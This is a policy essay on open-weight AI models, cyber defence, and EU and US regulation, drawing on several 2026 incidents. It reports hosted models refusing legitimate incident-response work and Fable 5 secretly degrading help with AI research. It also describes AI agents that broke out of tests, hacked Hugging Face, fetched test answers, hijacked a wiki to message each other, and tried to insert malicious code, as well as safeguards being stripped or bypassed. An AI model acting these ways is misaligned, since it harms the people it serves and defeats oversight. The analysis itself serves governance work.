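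Equal risk is also hard to establish when the safeguards address different problems. Cutting hacking material makes a model less useful to a criminal, but it would probably not have stopped K3 from fetching the answers in Frontier Security's test. A log of the agent's requests would have revealed that behavior. A developer that shows its model is bad at hacking has therefore not shown that the model can safely work as an agent without monitoring.

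The two duties therefore suit different parties. The developer of an open-weight model controls its training and release, so it can reasonably be required to keep the model's risk within a set limit, with the risk measured after auditors have tried to undo its safeguards. Whoever connects the model to the live internet controls the network, so they can reasonably be required to keep the same records as the provider of a hosted agent.

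## Hugging Face's use of a self-hosted model when hosted models refused

In July 2026, while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's models, Hugging Face found two good reasons why a defender might run a model that no provider can monitor.

Hugging Face's responders had to work through a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct what had happened, find out which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They gave the job to AI agents, which at first ran on leading commercial models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safeguards blocked the agents' requests because the requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and that these safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

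The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. Hugging Face estimates that its agents did in hours what would usually take days. This estimate compares AI with manual work, not GLM-5.2 with the hosted models.

Hugging Face did not name the hosted models at first. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the company's longer account, dated July 27, identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they had refused "a large part of that work". When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, one of its product heads told Fortune (2026) that the model's safeguards would initially block some harmless requests.

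The second reason was confidentiality. The log included references to working credentials, and Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own systems, so using the model didn't send any of this material elsewhere. Only Hugging Face could see what the model was doing, block it or switch it off.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable model that they can run themselves and have it ready before an incident. This is sensible advice for a company with the hardware and staff to follow it, but most victims of a break-in, unlike Hugging Face, are not in the business of hosting AI models. Hugging Face also says that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

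### What identical safeguards would cost

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further than the company's post, telling Fortune that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). He argues that attackers already use agents with no guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open models are the fastest way to supply them. His business depends on open models, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound. If every model had been required to have the safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's responders, they would have had no model to switch to.

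David Sacks, a former White House AI official, concluded from the same case that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. That doesn't follow, because some would-be attackers won't have the skill or hardware to run a freely available alternative, though its existence does make a refusal less useful.

Models have also refused to help other defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber defence competition, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the time. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts that meant the same without them. Incident responders can hardly avoid such words, since they appear in the evidence.

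Even a modest refusal rate can disrupt a long investigation. An investigation of ten conversations, each with an independent 12.2% chance of refusal, would finish without a refusal only about 27% of the time. The study dates from March, so newer models may behave differently. In the same study, an open-source model refused 6.6% of requests, so defenders who plan to rely on downloaded weights should test them on real attack data beforehand.

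Safeguards can also hinder researchers less visibly. Fable 5 originally gave deliberately weaker help with requests aimed at developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Willison reported that, after an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly send such requests to an older model instead. A hidden limit is particularly bad for research because a scientist could mistake its effect for a real result.

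These arguments are strong against identical refusals and classifiers but much weaker against monitored internet access. Reading a log doesn't require an internet connection. Hugging Face could have run GLM-5.2 offline, or behind an allowlist that recorded every outgoing request, without making the analysis worse. Confidentiality becomes a problem only if those records have to go to someone else.

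### Hosted models for verified defenders

Providers can also relax safeguards for defenders whose identity they have verified. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user as well as the model. After the break-in, OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to its programme for verified defenders.

Anthropic's programme is the more relevant one here, since its models had refused the work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers.

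| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on an organisation's systems, building attack tools | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None; the US government takes part in the review |

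Hugging Face's work would fall under Defense Access, but its agents did their analysis in hours, so even a two-day review would have been a long delay. The programme therefore mainly helps those who join before they need it. In July it also covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so joining would not have relaxed the safeguards on Fable.

Approved users can still run into refusals, which Anthropic says it is working to reduce. By default, approval covers only an organisation's own systems. A security firm that investigates break-ins for clients needs separate approval for each service it offers. An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) adds that the company considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel access, and is more cautious about applicants who mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions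 are reasonable, but they will exclude some genuine defenders.

Confidentiality is the hardest limit to remove. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data to check for misuse, except for some organisations that already have an exemption. It plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. That would help a company in Hugging Face's position, though the model would still run outside the company's systems.

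OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a different gap. According to OpenAI, the Daybreak Blue tier covers incident response, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards in that tier. Only the Red tier relaxes them, and individuals can't apply for it. A lone researcher can therefore get fewer refusals from some older models, but not from GPT-6.2 Astra, the most capable one.

A defender can also lose access to a hosted model through no fault of its own. In June the US government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the decision. Verified access works well for a well-prepared defender with a stable provider, but it doesn't replace a fallback that the defender controls.

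### Whom withholding delays

If defenders need models they control, withholding a model's weights harms them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses mathematically when withholding is justified despite that harm. It considers a laboratory whose model is useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep the model under its own control, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish them at once with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions.

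If the laboratory withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies can look for a substitute, and might steal the weights or use a foreign release. Defenders can also look for a substitute but may have fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to obtain.

Commey judges each policy by its total effect on society:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

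Here b is the benefit per year and H is the harm per year. The exponential term discounts later years at rate ρ, and I is a one-time loss from harm that can't be undone, such as the spread of weights that nobody can take back. The integral adds up all future years.

The harm depends partly on who gets a capable model and when. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute after a random wait, with a constant rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If release would give the group a capability worth q, the expected gain at that point, compared with withholding, is:

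gain from release = q × e^(−λt)

The paper's baseline figures give this result after one year:

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of finding a substitute (λ) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of still having none | 39% | 50% |
| Value of the capability (q) | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| Gain from release | 0.43 | 0.47 |

In one of Commey's examples, release helps defenders slightly more than adversaries, even though the capability is worth more to adversaries, because more of the adversaries would have found a substitute anyway. More generally, withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. When defenders find substitutes faster, release can help adversaries more. In another of Commey's examples, release adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries' capability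 as to defenders'.

This doesn't show that release is the better policy. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so release gives them nearly the full value of the model. When Commey includes these attackers along with the other costs and benefits, the best policy at the baseline is to give defenders a head start of about 1.7 years. It scores −1.07, ahead of open weights with safeguards (−1.11), controlled access (−1.46) and minimally restricted weights (−1.96). Commey chose the inputs for illustration, and each policy comes first under some of the values Commey tries.

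A head start also helps only if defenders use it to put working protection in place. If defenders take two years on average to deploy protection and adversaries find a substitute in three months, a one-year head start has only about an 11% chance of succeeding. Access programmes have the same problem, because software still has to be fixed after a defender is approved.

Commey says the most consequential structural assumption is how much benefit each policy brings. These benefits include privacy, competition and local control. The baseline sets them at 0.08 a year for controlled access and 0.34 a year for open weights with safeguards. At the paper's discount rate of 0.35, that difference adds up to 0.74, about twice the lead of safeguarded open weights over controlled access. If all four policies had the same benefits, controlled access would rank first. People who disagree about how valuable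 openness is therefore can't use the model to settle their argument.

The baseline's assumption that safeguards in published weights deter 62% of opportunistic misuse is also doubtful. If the safeguards deterred less than about 42%, safeguarded open weights would score below controlled access. A rate that low is plausible because testers have removed such safeguards quickly and people can easily share the altered copies.

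Commey also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, but a rival's open-weight release gives everyone a substitute on the same day, as the release of GLM-5.2 by Z.ai did. Some groups will still be unable to use such a model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which a small hospital is unlikely to own. Defenders in that position may need help with hardware and staff more than they need another open-weight model.

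Commey writes that the published accounts of the Hugging Face case do not show that ordinary hosted access caused the intrusion, or that releasing weights would have prevented it. The attacking models ran in a test with reduced safeguards, while the models that refused to help were ordinary commercial ones. No one measured how often hosted models refuse such work, how long an exemption would take, or how much GLM-5.2 contributed. Finding out would require trials in which responders handle matched incidents with different models.

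Commey suggests two ways to help defenders in an emergency without publishing weights. A provider could supply a vetted model for an important organisation to run on its own premises. It could also offer an emergency mode on its hosted model, limited to one incident and an isolated workspace, with a log that nobody can secretly alter and a review afterwards. The emergency mode would suit defenders who can't run a large model themselves, if they enrol in advance and can accept the provider handling their evidence. Running a model on-premises would keep the evidence in-house, as running GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face, but each copy would give thieves another chance to steal the weights.

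## What the EU AI Act can require of open-weight providers

Commey's suggestions for defenders would be voluntary. In the European Union, a developer that publishes weights also has legal duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The Act can require a developer to test a powerful model and reduce its risks before release. But its rules for general-purpose models apply to the provider and do not require someone who downloads the model to monitor its internet access.

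### Which open models lose the exemption

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Its provider is the organisation that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that offering a model for download or through an API counts as placing it on the market, and that the rules also bind companies based outside the EU.

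The European Commission's *Article 53* requires model providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. It exempts providers of open-source models from both documentation requirements, but not from the copyright policy or the summary.

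Some open-weight models don't qualify. The licence must let people use, modify and distribute the model, and the Commission adds that it must do so without monetisation. Kimi K3's licence might fail this test, since some businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

The exemption for open models never applies to a model with systemic risk. The Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models support research and are inherently transparent. Outsiders can examine the weights themselves, so this is a fair reason to require less paperwork. But publishing the weights also makes misuse easier, so it doesn't justify requiring less safety work on a model that could help with serious attacks.

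A model belongs to the systemic-risk class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than the threshold suggests, but its duties continue unless the Commission agrees.

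The class depends on a comparison with the most advanced models, so a developer whose model is six months behind could argue that the model no longer belongs in the class, even if it can carry out attacks that only the best models could carry out six months earlier. Moonshot made a similar argument in defense of K3.1 Pro. The Commission can reject such an argument.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice worry instead that the threshold will cover too many models. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years. They suggest updating the threshold or considering capabilities as well as computing power. Testing a model's capabilities with its refusals removed would suit open-weight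 models better.

### Article 55 after the download

Providers of systemic-risk models have four further duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces with the Act's definitions. All four make sense for a hosted model, but publishing the weights affects each differently.

The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. The provider can still do this after people download the model, because it has its own copy and can also test altered versions that other people share. But if testers find a problem, the provider can't fix the copies people already have.

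The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release and use. An open-weight developer has to do nearly all of its mitigation before release, and it should assess the model's risk as if users had removed every safeguard they can. If that risk is unacceptable, the only way to comply may be to keep the weights private.

Article 55 lets providers choose their safeguards and doesn't prescribe a particular one, such as a monitored connection. Publishing weights is therefore lawful in principle, even if the most dangerous models could not meet the standard. If those models were withheld, defenders would lose a tool they could run themselves. The European Commission (2026) plans a European blueprint for structured access to advanced AI for cybersecurity, which might reduce that loss, though not for defenders who have to keep evidence in-house.

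Incident reporting is harder after a model has been downloaded. The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". An open-weight provider cannot search transcripts on other people's servers, so it depends on users or victims to tell it about incidents. The duty still applies, but it may produce few reports.

The last duty is to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, partly to prevent theft. This matters a great deal before release, because a thief could publish the weights before the developer has finished assessing them. Once anyone can download the model, there is little left to protect except unreleased versions, such as the version of K3.1 Pro with its full hacking ability, if Moonshot kept it.

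### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these short duties into detailed commitments. The Code is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. Signing doesn't prove that a company complies with the Act, and a company that hasn't signed must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

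Signatories run lighter tests at chosen points in development, carry out a full risk assessment before release, and then do what the Code calls post-market monitoring. A company that hosts its model can use records of use for this monitoring, but an open-weight developer has to rely on other evidence, such as published research, incident databases and the modified versions that people share.

Signatories must also reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. One such reason the Code gives is that safeguards have become, or are likely to become, much less effective. This clearly applies once someone publishes a version of a model without its refusals, but by then the reassessment can only improve the developer's next release.

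Independent evaluation has more potential because it can happen earlier. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must have qualified outside evaluators assess a model unless they have shown that it is as safe as another model or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards.

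The developer must then decide whether to go ahead, based on whether the risk is acceptable under criteria it writes itself. It has to justify those criteria and give its framework to the AI Office, so the system depends on the AI Office being able to recognise weak criteria.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

The Commission wants to spare the many developers who fine-tune models for harmless purposes from the obligations of a provider. Under its guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, describes this threshold as a rule of thumb. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

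Removing refusals takes far less computing than that. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so that the threshold is 10²⁵. Someone removes its refusals in ten minutes (600 seconds) on 64 chips, each of which performs 10¹⁵ operations a second:

64 × 10¹⁵ × 600 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

This is about 1/260,000 of the threshold. If the job took a whole day, it would still use only about 1/1,800.

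The amount of computing used to remove a model's refusals is a poor measure of how much the change affects risk. Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing refusals can make a model far more willing to help with dangerous requests, and a regulator could reasonably call that a significant change in systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a person who removes a model's refusals can expect to have no obligations as a provider.

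A narrow exception would be better. It could require anyone who removes the safeguards from a systemic-risk model and publishes the result to notify the AI Office, however little computing the removal took. People who share such models anonymously would ignore the rule, but companies and the sites that host models would have a reason to follow it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests this model as an agent behind a gateway that records its internet requests and can block them, then publishes the weights. A third party removes the refusals and runs the model as an agent on its own server, with an open internet connection. The agent breaks into a company's systems.

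| Step | Who owes what | What nobody owes |
|---|---|---|
| Test behind the gateway | The developer notifies the Commission and assesses the model before release | A gateway, unless the developer needs one to keep the risk acceptable |
| Release of the weights | The developer meets Articles 53 and 55 in full, without the open-source exemption | A monitor that users can't remove |
| Removal of the refusals | The third party owes nothing as a provider | Notice to the developer or the AI Office |
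| Use as an agent | The third party follows any rules that apply to its particular use | Under the general-purpose rules, a record of the agent's traffic |
| Break-in | The developer reports it if it learns of it and the incident is serious | Under the general-purpose rules, a report from the third party |

The developer's test results are weak evidence about the model it released, because users don't have the gateway. Under the Code, signatories should consider the software that they can reasonably foresee others combining with a model. The developer should therefore also have tested the model without refusals and with a simulated open connection.

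The third party has the most control over the agent but the fewest duties. It could easily keep a log, but the rules for general-purpose models don't require one. The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments, the AI Omnibus, delayed them until December 2, 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. An agent that repairs software may never fall under the high-risk rules. Laws against hacking may apply after a break-in, but it is difficult to prove who was responsible without a log.

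The developer could also forbid use in the EU. A company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. That gives the AI Office someone to contact, although the company would be responsible for a model it didn't train. A person who ignores the licence and runs the model privately would probably not become a provider.

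### Whether the Act covers tests and internal use

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Article 2(8) also excludes them from the Act's scope, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in at Hugging Face probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason.

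However, MLex (2026) points out that the exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, though it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes from a contained test. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's development, and providers must notify the Commission before a model is finished if they know it will reach the threshold. These duties make sense only if the Act has some effect on models that developers intend to release.

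Article 55 duties are harder to apply to a model that nobody intends to release, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. If that model was already on the EU market, OpenAI had those duties for it, and using it in a test would not obviously suspend them.

The Act may reach further into internal use. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider can also place a model on the market by building it into its own system. Purely internal processes are excepted if they aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but this exception doesn't cover systemic-risk models. On this reading, a company whose staff rely on an unreleased frontier model for everyday work may already have Article 55 duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises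 how the company follows the Code, is narrower. It covers models deployed outside the company and only "in some cases" those used inside it, for risks from models that get around oversight.

### Whether the summer's incidents were serious incidents

Even if the Act applies, the provider has to report only serious incidents. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes the Act's definition, which covers an incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

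- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face case could plausibly qualify under the third item because the models obtained private data. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed it to the AI Office. The break-ins by Anthropic's models could also qualify if the models reached personal data. Mythos 5's failed attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project during AISI's test would probably not have qualified because it did no known harm, even though it revealed at least as much about the model as a successful attack would have.

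The same gap appears in a case involving a German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI's agents took over the dormant site for two months, made about 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. They stole nothing and did no measurable damage. The Code requires providers to report cybersecurity breaches within five days and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days, but the agents' behaviour doesn't clearly fit either category. OpenAI filed a report anyway, though the Commission wouldn't say when.

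Outside researchers discovered the agents' activity on the wiki, so reports can come late even when the developer runs the agents itself. European law should require a report whenever a model deliberately acts outside its limits, even if no one is harmed. Arnold and Llerena (2026) make a similar proposal for American law in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

### What the AI Office has done and could do

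The AI Omnibus did not postpone enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, and the official text of Article 53, as consolidated on July 27, shows no changes to the open-source exemption. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24 and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions about Article 55.

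Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office contacted OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The AI Office therefore seems to think it can at least ask about containment, even though lawyers dispute whether the Act covers testing.

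In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. An open letter from civil society groups urged the EU to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. As of early December, the AI Office's only publicly known enforcement steps were requests for information.

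Staffing may limit what the AI Office can do. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, 40 of its employees work on AI safety. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the safety unit alone.

The AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million and could be a severe penalty for a small open-weight developer. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can also obtain access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce its risks and, in serious cases, request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall it.

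Withdrawing a model can't recall weights that have already been downloaded, so the AI Office has to act before the weights are public. Its authority is least certain then, because the model may not yet be on the market. A staged release would help. If a developer first offers the model to EU customers through an API, the model is on the market, and the AI Office can use all its powers while the developer still holds the only copy. A hosted stage as short as Moonshot's would leave little time for an evaluation, so these powers would be much more useful if the developer held back the weights until the AI Office had a chance to test the model.

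## Who could enforce safeguards in the United States and across borders

The EU's AI Office can ask a provider to withdraw a model but has not publicly done so. In June 2026 the US government, which had no comparable AI law, made Anthropic withdraw its two most capable models within an evening.

Earlier that month, on June 2, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides using classified tests of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part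 authorises mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to every foreign national, including those who worked at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for all users. Willison, whose script was sending Fable a greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m.

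The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. Cyber Security News (2026) adds that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks and to disclose any malicious activity involving the two models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls.

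In under three weeks, the government obtained a new safeguard and a promise of monitoring. It could do this because Anthropic still held the only copies of the weights and could change what every customer received.

### Why such an order cannot recall a download

An export control "only works on something that lives in one place", as Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* puts it. In the week of the order, Moonshot released a version of Kimi K2.7 under a permissive licence, and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 followed within days. When Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report, Kimi K2.7 found the same ones. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable was not unusually dangerous, but the result is still awkward for the government. If Moonshot had received and obeyed the same letter, it could have closed its API and deleted its download page, but every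 copy already on a user's machine would have kept working.

A shutdown power written into law would have the same limit. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), on Representative Ted Lieu's website, cites the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents as reasons to create one. OpenAI's Control Room shows that a company can build a way to quickly stop models on its own servers, but nobody has an equivalent for downloaded weights.

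Export controls have almost the opposite legal weakness. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether using a hosted model counts as an export, because the user receives answers and never sees the weights. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Giving someone the weights probably would count, but the rules exempt software already in wide circulation. A January 2025 rule covered some closed weights but excluded published ones, as *The Open Weight Paradox* points out. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Export law therefore best fits unpublished weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that the controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

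Another part of the executive order applies more directly to people who run downloaded weights. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Prosecutors don't need the developer's cooperation, but they must find the user, and they can act only after the harm. A case would also be harder to bring if the agent broke in without its user's knowledge, as the models did in the summer's tests.

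### A voluntary framework that few people can read

The June order seems to have made the government's voluntary requests harder for developers to refuse, even though no statute requires them to get approval. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got approval for a broad launch on July 8. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, which seems a fair description of the companies' position.

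The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still could not tell, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to testers such as AISI, which needs access to American models before release. Outsiders also can't tell whether the government asks developers to monitor their models' internet access.

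The order's focus gives some reason to doubt it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order continues a shift from whether models act on human values to cybersecurity. A test of hacking ability can show that a model is able to break into a company, but the summer's incidents also depended on whether a model would do so unasked.

Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review, and would apply the same protections to restrictions on open-weight models. This would be better than the present arrangement because a developer could challenge a mistaken order and other companies could learn from the reasons given. But an order still wouldn't be effective once a model's weights had been published.

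### State law and models that stay inside the company

State laws deal more directly with models that a company uses but has not released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares California's frontier AI law, SB 53, with New York's RAISE Act and with federal and European rules. Both states had enacted their laws by the end of 2025.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
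|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Summaries of internal use | Every quarter | Every quarter |
| Register of covered developers | No | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for covered employees | No |
| Independent verification | No | No |

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in both laws. The laws explicitly cover internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined, so a company could argue that its own use doesn't qualify. They also don't define which changes to a model require a new disclosure between regular reports, even though developers often change internal models continuously, without the fixed versions that customers expect. Regulators receive summaries of risk without the underlying test data, so they depend on the company to tell them which internal systems exist and how staff use them.

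The Hugging Face break-in illustrates the last gap. A 15-day deadline would hardly have mattered, since OpenAI went public two days after it noticed suspicious activity. The long delay was the 11 days between models reaching the internet and OpenAI noticing. A duty to report incidents is useful only if the company monitors its models closely enough to detect incidents. Quarterly summaries would be more informative if they had to state how much internal use the company monitored and how quickly its staff responded to alerts.

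A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request a developer's code, training data and weights. But Kwon and Casper note that its enforcement provisions apply only when a developer releases a system outside the company. All these rules focus on developers. A bank that downloads an open-weight model for its own staff is deploying it internally, in the ordinary sense, but would probably not have to file any of these reports because it did not develop the model.

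### Five possible enforcers for open weights

If the user controls the weights, any outside enforcement has to come from someone the user still deals with. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement controls on running models and finds that 15 already have commercial versions.

That number is less encouraging than it sounds, because a control gets the top rating if a major provider already uses the underlying technology, even if the control is incomplete or easy to attack. The ratings also concern models that commercial providers serve, so they are of little use for judging a model on a user's own hardware. They are mainly one researcher's judgement, although a second rater scored seven of the controls and agreed exactly on five. Ansari finds no control adequate against a state-level organisation that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove a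 control inside the model, but controls on the platform around it can survive, which is a reason to look at the businesses around an open-weight model.

| Possible enforcer | What it can see | What it can block | How a user could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer, through its licence | Public products and shared copies | Legal permission to use the model | Ignore the licence and run the model privately |
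| Site that hosts downloads | Uploads and the accounts that download them | New downloads from that site | Get a copy elsewhere |
| Cloud firm | The customer, the computing used and the addresses contacted | The account, the machines and their connections | Buy hardware or rent it abroad |
| Maker of agent software | Nothing on a private machine, unless the software sends reports | Actions that the software's settings forbid | Change the software or use another program |
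| Operator of a website | Requests to that site | Those requests | Make the agent look like an ordinary visitor |

A licence is the weakest of these against someone who intends harm. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. Meta could object but had no technical way to stop it. A licence has more effect on a company that openly sells access to the model, because the developer can find and sue that company. If Moonshot made monitored internet access a condition of its separate agreements for Kimi K3, a large hosting company would probably comply to avoid losing a popular product.

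Download sites such as Hugging Face can act on many copies of a model at once, by removing it or by asking people to identify themselves before they download it. But they don't see what people do with the file afterwards. They would also struggle to inspect every upload, since Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025. A narrower, more realistic duty would be to check altered versions of the few most capable models and remove those whose makers had stripped out the safeguards.

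Removal slows people down but doesn't stop them, because anyone with a copy can pass it on. At 8 bits for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over six hours. Identity checks also burden honest users. An article in Just Security objects that export controls on open models would force developers to vet everyone who wants a copy, which would defeat the purpose of open access and do little about domestic misuse. That is a good objection to checks on every model, but it is less persuasive for a handful of models that can carry out serious attacks.

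Cloud firms have the most control over the largest open-weight models, because few users own enough hardware to run them. If a cloud firm runs the model for its customers, it receives the whole conversation and can add classifiers, as OpenAI does for its own models. If it only rents out machines, it still knows who is paying and which addresses the machines contact, although encryption usually hides the content. Either way, it can cut the connection or close the account.

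Ansari discusses proposals to make cloud firms verify their customers, as banks do. Verification is easier for training, where a few identifiable customers book large amounts of computing for long periods, than for running models, where programs send huge numbers of small requests. A customer can also move to a cloud firm in another country. Developers keep finding ways to compress capable models to fit on consumer hardware, so cloud firms will have less control over any given level of ability as time passes.

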